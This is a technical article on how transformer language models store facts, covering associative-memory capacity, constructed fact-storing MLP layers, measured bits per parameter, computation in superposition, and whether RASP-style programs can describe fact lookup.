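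With 100,000 subjects, 100,000 different answers and vectors of 3,000 dimensions, the output for one subject is the correct answer's vector, with length 1, plus interference with a length of about 5.8. This is too noisy to use as a copy of the answer's vector, but the noise spreads over 3,000 dimensions, so its component along any one answer's direction is only about 0.1. The correct answer's score therefore exceeds a given wrong answer's by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, and the wrong answer wins only if the interference is more than six standard deviations from its average. Over all 10¹⁰ comparisons of a correct answer with a wrong one, the expected number of mistakes is below one.

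This works because the model only has to pick the answer with the largest score. Nichani and colleagues compare their setting with Hopfield networks, an older associative memory that has to reproduce the stored pattern. Choosing from a fixed list of answers instead raises the capacity from about d to about d².

### Why the hidden layer helps

The plain sum of matrices is less reliable in the running example because 100 subjects share each answer. Their contributions to that answer's score are no longer multiplied by the small overlap between different answers. With 3,000 dimensions, the 100 subjects that share a wrong answer together shift its score by about 0.18, up or down at random. If we assume the interference is normally distributed, the memory would get roughly one subject in twelve wrong, even though these facts carry fewer bits than 100,000 different answers would. Nichani and colleagues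 note that the capacity of a linear memory can be as low as d when subjects share answers.

An MLP layer can avoid this problem by making the subjects overlap less. Suppose each hidden unit starts with random incoming weights. Two subjects with nearly perpendicular vectors then produce patterns of activity across the hidden units that, with a suitable nonlinearity, are even closer to perpendicular. With enough units, the output approximates

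Σ_z u_f(z) (e_z · eₓ)ᵏ

for some power k. For the correct subject the dot product is 1, and stays 1 when raised to any power. A typical overlap of 0.03 shrinks to 0.0009 when squared and to 0.000027 when cubed.

A finite number of hidden units only approximates the power, which adds another error. In the proof by Nichani and colleagues, the variance of this error is proportional to N/(hd), where h is the number of hidden units, so hd has to exceed N by a factor that is a power of log N. Such a layer has 2hd weights. Doubling the vector width d therefore helps about as much as doubling the number of hidden units, whereas a table with one row per fact needs N hidden units whatever the width.

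Unlike a table, the full construction stores the facts in small changes to the random incoming weights. The change to each hidden unit's weights is a weighted sum of the vectors of all N subjects, so every unit helps store every fact. Removing one unit would slightly disturb many answers and probably erase none.

Nichani and colleagues tested the prediction by training small networks and finding the largest N for which the networks reached 99% accuracy. When the number of possible answers was fixed at 32, N grew in proportion to the number of MLP weights. In one-layer transformers, attention parameters could partly replace MLP parameters, because the matrices that attention heads use to copy information can also serve as associative memories. This is one reason the Qwen-type models described earlier could plausibly store facts in attention layers.

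They also proved a lower bound for any architecture. Storing N random facts with M possible answers takes at least N log₂ M bits, the formula that gave 10⁶ bits above. A model with only half that many bits does best, roughly, by storing the answers for the half of the subjects that come up most often and guessing the rest.

### One weight per entry

The theorem for MLP layers guarantees that a certain number of parameters is enough, but according to Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, that number exceeds the minimum by a factor of about (log M)¹¹. For M = 1,000 answers and natural logarithms, the factor is 1.7 billion. The construction needs fewer parameters than this in practice, but Dugan and colleagues wanted one whose guarantee is close to the minimum.

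They use gated MLP layers, which are common in current language models. A gated layer has two matrices of incoming weights, G and A. Each hidden unit computes one weighted sum with each matrix, applies a nonlinearity to the first and multiplies the two results. The first sum acts as a gate that determines whether the second gets through.

Their simplest case resembles a Tracr table with two inputs. Suppose each subject's name has two different parts from a list of 317, and their order matters. This gives 317 × 316 = 100,172 possible subjects, just enough for the example. The vector for the name (i, j) has a 1 in dimension i, a −1 in dimension j and 0 elsewhere. Each possible first part i has one hidden unit, whose gate, ReLU(xᵢ), is 1 if the name begins with part i and 0 otherwise. In the unit whose gate is 1, the second sum equals the weight for part j times −1. If that weight is −7, the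 layer outputs −7 × −1 = 7.

So 317 hidden units can store an arbitrary number for each of about 100,000 subjects. Each pair needs only one weight of its own, whereas Tracr's table would need a hidden unit for every pair. The layer is still a lookup table, with its entries written directly into A.

To store one of 1,000 answers, the layer can represent each answer as ten binary digits, each 1 or −1, which is enough for 1,024 answers. This takes ten copies of the construction, with a total of 3,170 hidden units. The matrices A and G have about 10⁶ weights each, and the output matrix adds about 32,000, so the total is about 2 × 10⁶. If an answer's score is the dot product of its digits with the output, the correct answer scores 10 and all others score at most 8. The facts take up about 10⁶ weights of one bit each, exactly as many bits as they contain. The weights in G do not depend on the facts.

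Dugan and colleagues extend this to almost any set of subject vectors. They choose G at random and then find A by solving a system of linear equations, with one equation per subject. The system has a solution if A has at least as many weights as there are subjects. They compress the answers' vectors with a random matrix instead of using binary digits. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a number of dimensions proportional to log M is enough to keep the correct score the highest. A second matrix then expands the compressed answer. Both steps after the hidden units are linear, so they can be merged into W₂.

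The required size also depends on how well separated the answers' vectors are. If two answers have nearly the same vector, the output must be more precise to favour the right one. Dugan and colleagues define a measure of this separation, the decodability ρ, and prove that their construction needs a number of parameters proportional to N log M/ρ². The measure predicts the size of trained MLPs about as well as the size of constructed ones, with R² above 0.97 for both.

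### What attention delivers

A transformer's MLP layer rarely receives a subject's exact vector, because attention also lets through traces of other words. A tiny margin is enough when the input is exact, but any disturbance can then change the answer. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with sequences that contain one meaningful token among random filler tokens. They trained an MLP to store the facts, froze it and placed it after attention that had to find the meaningful token. The MLP stored all the facts as soon as every margin was positive, but the full transformer reached high accuracy only once the margins were clearly above zero. Tracr's two-input tables have a similar weakness, because their thresholds leave no room for inexact inputs.

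Garcia and colleagues therefore designed an MLP whose margin they can predict. Each hidden unit multiplies two random weighted sums of the input, which makes the layer as a whole respond approximately to the square of the overlap between subjects. For random vectors and as many answers as subjects, the smallest margin is at least about

1 − C√(N log N/(hd))

where C is a constant. Solving for the size at which this stays positive gives a number of parameters proportional to N log N, the same growth as the minimum. Their count treats the parameters as real numbers, and with limited precision the number of bits is larger by another logarithmic factor.

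Both groups also measured how many parameters different MLPs need to store the same facts. For Garcia and colleagues, the table gives the results of a more efficient version that fits the weights to the subjects and answers by least squares:

| | Compared with the construction of Nichani and colleagues | Compared with trained MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Dugan and colleagues | 5 to 150 times fewer | about 20 times more |
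| Garcia and colleagues, MLP alone | 10 to 104 times fewer | 6 to 10 times more |
| Garcia and colleagues, in a transformer | 15 to 63 times fewer | up to 3 times more |

Gradient descent still finds smaller solutions than any of these constructions. When Dugan and colleagues trained both halves of their design instead of calculating the weights, it went from needing about 20 times as many parameters as ordinary training to about 4 times as many. Compressing the answers may therefore take fewer parameters than it seems, and much of the excess probably comes from how the construction chooses its weights.

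Trained MLPs may match the constructed ones in size but work differently. Garcia and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, any MLP can be rewritten exactly as an associative memory in which each stored example contributes its output, weighted by its similarity to the input. But the theorem covers almost any MLP, so it would also apply to one that computes modular addition. Like calling hidden units keys and values, it is a way of describing the layer, and it cannot show by itself that training stored separate facts.

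Editing experiments are cleaner in a constructed transformer than in GPT-2 because the location of the facts is known. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on text about books and authors, with all the facts in a frozen MLP. They then replaced this MLP with one in which 10% of the facts were different. Without further training, the transformer gave the new answers for the changed facts and the old answers for the rest. It scored 0.999 on a combined measure of editing quality, compared with 0.550 for the best existing method for editing weights. The experiment used only one layer and made-up facts, so it does not show that MLP layers in a large language model could be replaced in the same way.

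### Two bits per parameter

The rate of 2 bits per parameter comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained GPT-2-style models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all drawn at random. The biographies also gave the city where the person worked, which depended only on the employer. The same fact appeared in many different wordings.

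Because Allen-Zhu and Li generated the facts, they could calculate exactly how much information they contained. One person's attributes, including a random choice of pronoun, carry about 47.6 bits. Their capacity ratio also credits a model for knowing which names exist:

R = [N log₂(N₀/e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀/e^p₂)] / P

Here N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and P is the number of parameters. The model's remaining losses on names and attributes are p₁ and p₂. If the model has stored every fact, p₂ is 0 and p₁ is the logarithm of N. For 100,000 people, each name then contributes about 10.6 bits, and the total is about 5.8 million bits.

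After 1,000 exposures to each fact in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. This held for different depths and widths, and for other kinds of random data. At this rate, the 5.8 million bits would fit into about 2.9 million parameters. The example of 100,000 subjects needs only 500,000 parameters because it has fewer bits per subject and assumes the names are given. A transformer of that size would be slightly smaller than any in these main experiments, so the figure is an extrapolation.

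Less favourable conditions lowered the capacity:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Each fact seen 100 times instead of 1,000 | about 1 bit per parameter |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits after training | no noticeable loss |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits after training | about 0.7 bits per parameter |
| No MLP layers, each fact seen 1,000 times | still close to 2 bits per parameter |
| No MLP layers, each fact seen 100 times | more than 1.5 times lower than with them |
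| Seven parts useless text to one part useful, 100 times | 20 times lower |

The last row matters for models trained on internet text. If a model stores 1 bit per parameter when it sees each fact 100 times, a 20-fold loss leaves 0.05 bits per parameter, so storing the 100,000 facts would take about 20 million parameters. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Models without MLP layers could store almost as much after long training, so the figure of 2 bits per parameter applies to the whole transformer, not to its MLP layers alone.

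### 3.6 bits per parameter

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure from a different experiment. They trained GPT-style models on sequences of tokens drawn uniformly at random, so that no token helps to predict the next. A model can predict such a sequence better than chance only by memorising it.

Morris and colleagues used compression to measure how much a model can memorise. If there are 1,024 possible tokens, for example, writing down each one takes 10 bits without the model. If the trained model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/4, writing it down takes only 2 bits with the model, so the model has memorised 8 bits about that token. They added up these savings over the whole dataset and made the dataset larger until the total stopped growing. This maximum is the model's capacity.

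Morris and colleagues measured an average capacity of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, across models with about 80,000 to 7 million parameters. They summarise the result as about 3.6. Doubling the precision of the weights hardly increased capacity, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that rounding from 16 to 8 bits hardly reduced it.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 100,000 facts would need only about 280,000 parameters. But this figure and the lower one from Allen-Zhu and Li measure different quantities, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes the higher figure as a refinement of the lower and combines them into a range of 2 to 4 bits. In the random sequences used by Morris and colleagues, every token counts as memorised information, and there is nothing else to learn. The biographies also contain ordinary sentences, which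 take up some of a model's capacity, but Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes. Their models also have to find a fact from a person's name in varying sentences, while the models of Morris and colleagues only have to continue sequences they have seen. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributes to the gap.

The rate can also be much lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows the method of Morris and colleagues but trains its transformers on random labels. Across six model widths, capacity grew by about 0.785 bits per additional parameter. At that rate, the 100,000 facts would take about 1.3 million parameters. Capacity was again roughly proportional to the number of parameters. All of these experiments support that proportionality, but they don't establish a particular constant.

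A parameter count is hard to interpret without knowing the precision of each parameter. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) therefore multiplies the number of parameters by the bits needed to store each one to estimate the model's total size. Nichani and colleagues point to networks that can memorise N labels with about √N parameters, but each parameter then needs about √N bits. For 100,000 labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, that is about 316 parameters of about 316 bits each, which is still about 100,000 bits in total. The construction would fail with ordinary 16-bit weights.

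### Computing in superposition

An associative memory relies on superposition, since its subjects share dimensions. But representing many features in superposition takes far less space than computing new ones from them. To represent a feature, such as "the first name is Michael", a model only needs a direction that is nearly perpendicular to the others. To recognise Michael Jordan, it has to compute a new feature by combining this one with the feature for "Jordan".

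*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) studies this kind of step. Its networks receive many true/false features in superposition and must compute the logical "and" of pairs of them in a single layer. The paper constructs a network that computes many more new features than it has hidden units and outputs them in superposition too.

A simplified example without superposition in the input shows why this is possible. Suppose there are 1,000 features and 5,000 hidden units, and each unit reads a random tenth of the features and computes

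ReLU(number of its features that are on − 1)

This is Tracr's unit for a pair, except that it reads about 100 features instead of two. For any given pair, about 50 units read both features. If both are on and everything else is off, all 50 units output 1, so their average is 1. If only one of the two is on, along with an unrelated feature, about five of the 50 units also read the unrelated feature, so the average is about 0.1. The averages distinguish nearly all of the 499,500 possible pairs, or about 100 pairs per hidden unit. As with superposition in general, this works only when few features are on at once.

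*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves limits on how far such savings can go. For a broad class of tasks, including pairwise logical operations and permutations, the number of hidden units needed to compute n features grows at least as fast as √(n log n), and the number of parameters at least as fast as n log n. The paper also gives a construction for pairwise "and" that comes close to these limits, with about √(n log n) hidden units and n (log n)² parameters. Representing n features without computing them can take as few as log n dimensions.

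Ignoring unknown constants, the lower bounds for 100,000 features are about 1,300 hidden units and 1.7 million parameters, compared with 17 dimensions for representing the features. The constants matter. For instance, keeping the overlap between 100,000 random directions to at most 0.2 takes about 1,000 dimensions instead of 17.

The bound on parameters for permutations comes from the same kind of counting as the 10⁶ bits for the facts. There are n! ways to rearrange n features, so a network that can be set to any of them needs at least log₂(n!) bits, or about 1.5 million for n = 100,000. Superposition can spread these bits over far fewer hidden units than there are features, but each unit then needs many informative weights. Adler and Shavit conclude that a network's parameter count is a good estimate of how many features it can compute.

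## Whether a program can describe a large store of facts

The claim that lookup-table programs cannot describe how a language model stores facts can mean that no such program can represent the facts (expression), that any program representing them is as long as a list of them (length), or that the program works differently from the model (mechanism). These claims need separate tests because a program can give every answer correctly and still describe the model's mechanism poorly.

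### Expression

The claim about expression is false. A finite set of facts is a function with finitely many inputs, and RASP accepts any function in an elementwise operation. For athletes whose names have two tokens, two lines are enough:

```
previous = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
answer   = sport[previous, tokens]
```

The first line copies the previous token to each position, and the second looks up the pair of tokens in a table called `sport`. At the end of "Michael Jordan", `previous` is "Michael" and `answer` is "basketball".

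A program can even reproduce a whole transformer. Huang and colleagues build such a program in the first step of their decompilation method. This step requires layer normalisation to be linear, and they cite evidence that fine-tuning can make it linear in trained language models with little loss of performance. The program needs a separate variable for every path that information can take through the attention heads. With 12 heads per layer, the number of variables grows about 13-fold with each layer, so the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers, would need about 50 trillion.

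RASP maps a sequence to a discrete output sequence, whereas a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The model's components often raise or lower some of these probabilities. Lindner and colleagues write that RASP and Tracr cannot model this kind of computation, although an extension might. Shaw and colleagues likewise say that ALTA does not support probabilistic outputs and has only limited support for numerical computation.

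D-RASP does not have this limit, so the limit applies to particular languages rather than to programs in general. Several lines of a D-RASP program can each add to the score of every token, and a softmax turns the totals into probabilities. This suits the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues describe.

### Length

For arbitrary facts, the claim about length is true, by the same kind of counting that gave the minimum size for weights. With N subjects and M possible answers, there are Mᴺ possible sets of facts, and each needs a different program. A program is a string of bits, and fewer than 2ᴸ strings are shorter than L bits, so covering every set takes programs of up to about

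N log₂ M bits

which is the length of a plain list of the answers. Few sets can do much better, because fewer than one in 2ᵏ can have a program that is k bits shorter than the list. In the earlier example of 100,000 subjects, where the list takes about a million bits, fewer than one set in 10³⁰⁰⁰ has a program that is even 1% shorter.

The argument holds for any programming language, and it gives trained models no advantage over programs. A program can store the million bits in a 125-kilobyte file, while the 500,000 parameters that a transformer would need take up a megabyte at the usual 16 bits each. Tracr's compiled weights are far larger than either, but the cause is the one-hot encoding, not the program's length.

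The number of lines in a program may not show how many facts it stores. The program for athletes has two lines however many rows `sport` has. In the exact translation into D-RASP, the number of lines does not depend on the width of the transformer. If a wider model stores more facts, they go into the matrices and functions that the lines refer to. A fair measure of a program's length therefore has to include the contents of its tables, matrices and functions.

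The counting argument shows that nearly all sets of facts lack a short program, but it cannot show this for a particular set, such as real athletes and their sports. Real facts are not random, and a list that looks arbitrary may have regularities that nobody has noticed.

### Mechanism

A one-hot table treats every name as a separate case, while a trained model gives similar names overlapping vectors. A small example shows why this matters even when both give the right answers. Suppose a name's vector is the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, scaled to length 1, and that all these parts are perpendicular. Two names that share one part then have an overlap of 0.5. If a memory stores only the facts that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball, the score for basketball depends on the mechanism:

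| | Michael Jordan | Tim Duncan | Michael Duncan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot table | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Associative memory | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Associative memory with cubed overlaps | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

All three mechanisms recall the stored facts equally well, but they differ on Michael Duncan. In the plain associative memory, his name has an overlap of 0.5 with each stored name, so the memory cannot distinguish him from a basketball player. If the memory also stored the fact that he plays baseball, the two sports would tie, and one more basketball player called Michael would produce a wrong answer. With cubed overlaps, a wrong answer would require more than eight basketball players who share one of his names. The one-hot table would never make this mistake, so it cannot predict which names a model will confuse.

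Pythia seems to lie somewhere between these mechanisms. The Google DeepMind team measured how far the vector at the end of an athlete's name departs from a simple sum of contributions from the first and last names. On a scale from 0% for a pure sum to 100% for no additive structure, the vector was at about 30% after layer 2 and about 50% after layer 6, where the lookup ends. The vectors for similar names therefore still overlap considerably. But the measurement covers the whole vector, including information such as the first name itself, so it does not show how often Pythia gets a sport wrong because of a similar name.

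A one-hot table also needs only one layer, with one active hidden unit per answer, whereas Pythia's lookup involves many units in several layers. A programmer could split the table across layers, but a readable program needs meaningful intermediate variables. The Google DeepMind team argue that memorised facts provide none, leaving a model only with what they call microfeatures, such as "this is Michael Jordan", which apply to a single input or a few closely related ones. In their view, the only complete account of the lookup in meaningful steps is then the list of inputs and outputs.

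This conclusion follows from the team's definition of pure memorisation, so it applies to real facts only as far as they are arbitrary. It also does not rule out structure in how the hidden units combine. For example, each unit might be a weak classifier, only slightly better than chance, but with errors largely independent of the others', so that the sum is reliable. The team found no efficient way to search hypotheses of this kind, and they doubt that a confirmed one would have much practical use without meaningful intermediate steps.

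### A short program with a table as data

It may be unnecessary to know how the lookup works. A program that searches a telephone directory is short and easy to understand, although the directory is long and can only be described by listing its entries. On this view, the program for recalling facts consists of the steps that assemble a name, look it up, select the requested attribute and output it, and the facts themselves are data.

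In the opening post of *Fact Finding*, Nanda and colleagues recommend something close to this after failing to explain the lookup in Pythia. They compare the early MLP layers to the token embedding, the table at the start of a language model that holds one vector for each token. The early layers would supply one vector for each known name that spans several tokens. Researchers could then study what these vectors contain and how later layers use them without explaining the steps inside the lookup. Nanda and colleagues count their failure as evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering an entire model, but they expect most of the computation that matters for practical questions to happen in later layers.

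Such a program would show where in the model a fact becomes available and how the model selects it. It would be less informative about names outside the table. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token strings, and a table of known athletes covers very few of them. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to confirm that every fact the layers supply has been found, although researchers can measure how much of the model's performance the known facts account for. The program would also be misleading about editing, because a table row can be changed without affecting the other rows, whereas changing one association in overlapping weights can disturb the rest.

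Researchers could test whether the table is good enough by substituting it for the five MLP layers in Pythia. Lindner and colleagues suggest adapting Tracr to compile only part of a model, so that researchers can replace a trained component with one they have written. If the later layers still worked normally on ordinary text, the table would contain everything they need. If performance dropped, the original layers must have supplied something the table does not. Neither result would show how the original layers compute their output.

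### Rules with exceptions

Many facts are partly predictable. A surname often hints at a nationality, and most English nouns form their plural with an "s", although "child" does not. The Google DeepMind team call this memorisation with rules of thumb. A program can use such patterns by applying a rule and listing only the exceptions.

The saving can be large. Suppose a program has to give the nationalities of 100,000 people, with 100 equally common possibilities. A plain list takes about 664,000 bits. Suppose also that there are 10,000 surnames, that the most likely nationality for each surname is right 80% of the time, and that the exceptions are random:

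| | Bits |
|---|---|
| One nationality for each surname | 66,000 |
| Which people are exceptions | 72,000 |
| The nationalities of the exceptions | 133,000 |
| Total | 271,000 |

The rules reduce the length by almost 60%, but three quarters of what remains is needed for the 20,000 exceptions.

Some facts can also be predicted from others. If a program already stores each athlete's team, it can find the athlete's sport in a short table that lists the sport each team plays. The Google DeepMind team give a similar example with coloured shapes. A point's colour and shape can't be predicted from its position, but blue points are nearly always circles. Storing colour and shape together should therefore take less space than storing them separately.

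Rules of this kind would explain part of a model's behaviour, including some of its mistakes. For example, a model that relies on surnames should tend to get rarely seen exceptions wrong. The rules would also give researchers meaningful intermediate variables to look for, such as the likely nationality of a name. But the model may not use a regularity that exists in the data, and the exceptions would still have to be listed. For athletes' sports, the Google DeepMind team think that Pythia does considerably better than such clues would allow, so most of that task remains memorisation.

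### Sparse features as rows

Another way to keep the lookup table is to replace hidden units with the features of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder. A row would then begin with a feature for one person, as in the idealised account of recall above. The program would not need one-hot variables. ALTA, for instance, has set variables, which can hold several values at once, so one variable could record that a name belongs to a person, an athlete and a basketball player.

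Nanda and colleagues did not train sparse autoencoders in this project, but they think it fairly likely that the model has a feature for each person it has stored facts about. Finding these features would take an extremely wide autoencoder. The resulting program would show which person the model has recognised and which attributes follow. It could also describe overlapping vectors, because the features need not be perpendicular.

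However, it would not be short, because a feature for a single person is a microfeature, and a program with one such feature per person is again a list. It also would not explain how the weights turn "Michael" and "Jordan" into the feature. Each hidden unit applies its nonlinearity to a mixture of many features. If a feature is spread over all the units in a layer rather than represented by one, then in principle one has to understand every unit to see how the layer computes it. Nanda and colleagues therefore expect sparse autoencoders to help more with understanding what the model represents than with understanding how it performs the lookup.

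### Variables with overlapping values

A language could also drop the one-hot encoding, as D-RASP does where necessary. Most of its variables have one dimension per token or position, but the output of an MLP layer can remain in the transformer's own vector space, where the dimensions have no names. Huang and colleagues expect such variables to remain when, for example, an MLP layer's output passes through attention and then into another MLP layer, but this did not happen in their experiments on small models. Recalling a fact may well involve such a path, since early MLP layers look up the attributes and attention carries them to a later position.

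A program with these variables could reproduce graded scores, confusions between similar names, and how several layers work together. But if every function in it is a trained MLP and every variable is a vector of unnamed numbers, the program only rewrites the weights in another notation, so it explains very little of the mechanism even though it describes it exactly.

A more useful dialect might have an instruction for associative memory. The programmer would give a list of facts and a vector for each subject and answer, and the instruction would add up the associations as in the earlier example. The program would be about as readable as a table, and a reader could use the overlaps between the vectors to predict which facts interfere. The list would be no shorter than the table, and the vectors would take up additional space. The program would describe a trained model only if that model combined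 its facts in the same way. Nobody has shown this for a large language model, and constructed memories that store the same facts can work quite differently.

A model compiled from a program into overlapping variables also may not keep following that program. When Lindner and colleagues compressed their sorting model, the way it stored a variable changed. They call this a setback for the compiler, but also an opportunity to learn how networks naturally represent a computation.

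Overlapping variables don't necessarily let programs express more. Huang and colleagues prove that if D-RASP has no position variables, rounds its values and places some restrictions on its matrices, it defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP, which has only counts and truth values. The reason to add overlapping variables is to describe the mechanism more accurately.

### Whole language models

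The researchers who design these languages do not expect them to cover entire language models. Lindner and colleagues write that "we will likely never compile full-fledged language models". They regard compiled models as a step between very simple examples and trained models, and warn that results may not carry over to trained models. Working on a compiled model is only a minimum standard for an interpretability tool, because the tool may rely on the model's neatly separated variables. Shaw and colleagues note that ALTA's compiler can produce only a small part of a transformer's possible weight settings.

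Huang and colleagues think a language model as a whole is unlikely to have a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied, covering both grammar and world knowledge, but that it may contain short programs for individual tasks. Their main example is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. If "Michael Jordan" appears in a text and "Michael" appears again later, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Jordan". Other researchers have found such heads in language models, and Huang and colleagues recovered an equivalent program from a small transformer trained to copy strings. Whether their method can find more of these programs in large models is an open question.

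An induction head works for names it has never seen, so the program describing it stays the same length however many names there are, but a program for a store of arbitrary facts has to grow with the number of facts. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) write in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* that the mechanisms behind fact storage "are still unclear". They describe most earlier work as forensic, because researchers started with a large trained model and tried to work out where the facts were. They avoid that search by constructing layers themselves, but this doesn't show whether training arrives at the same mechanism.
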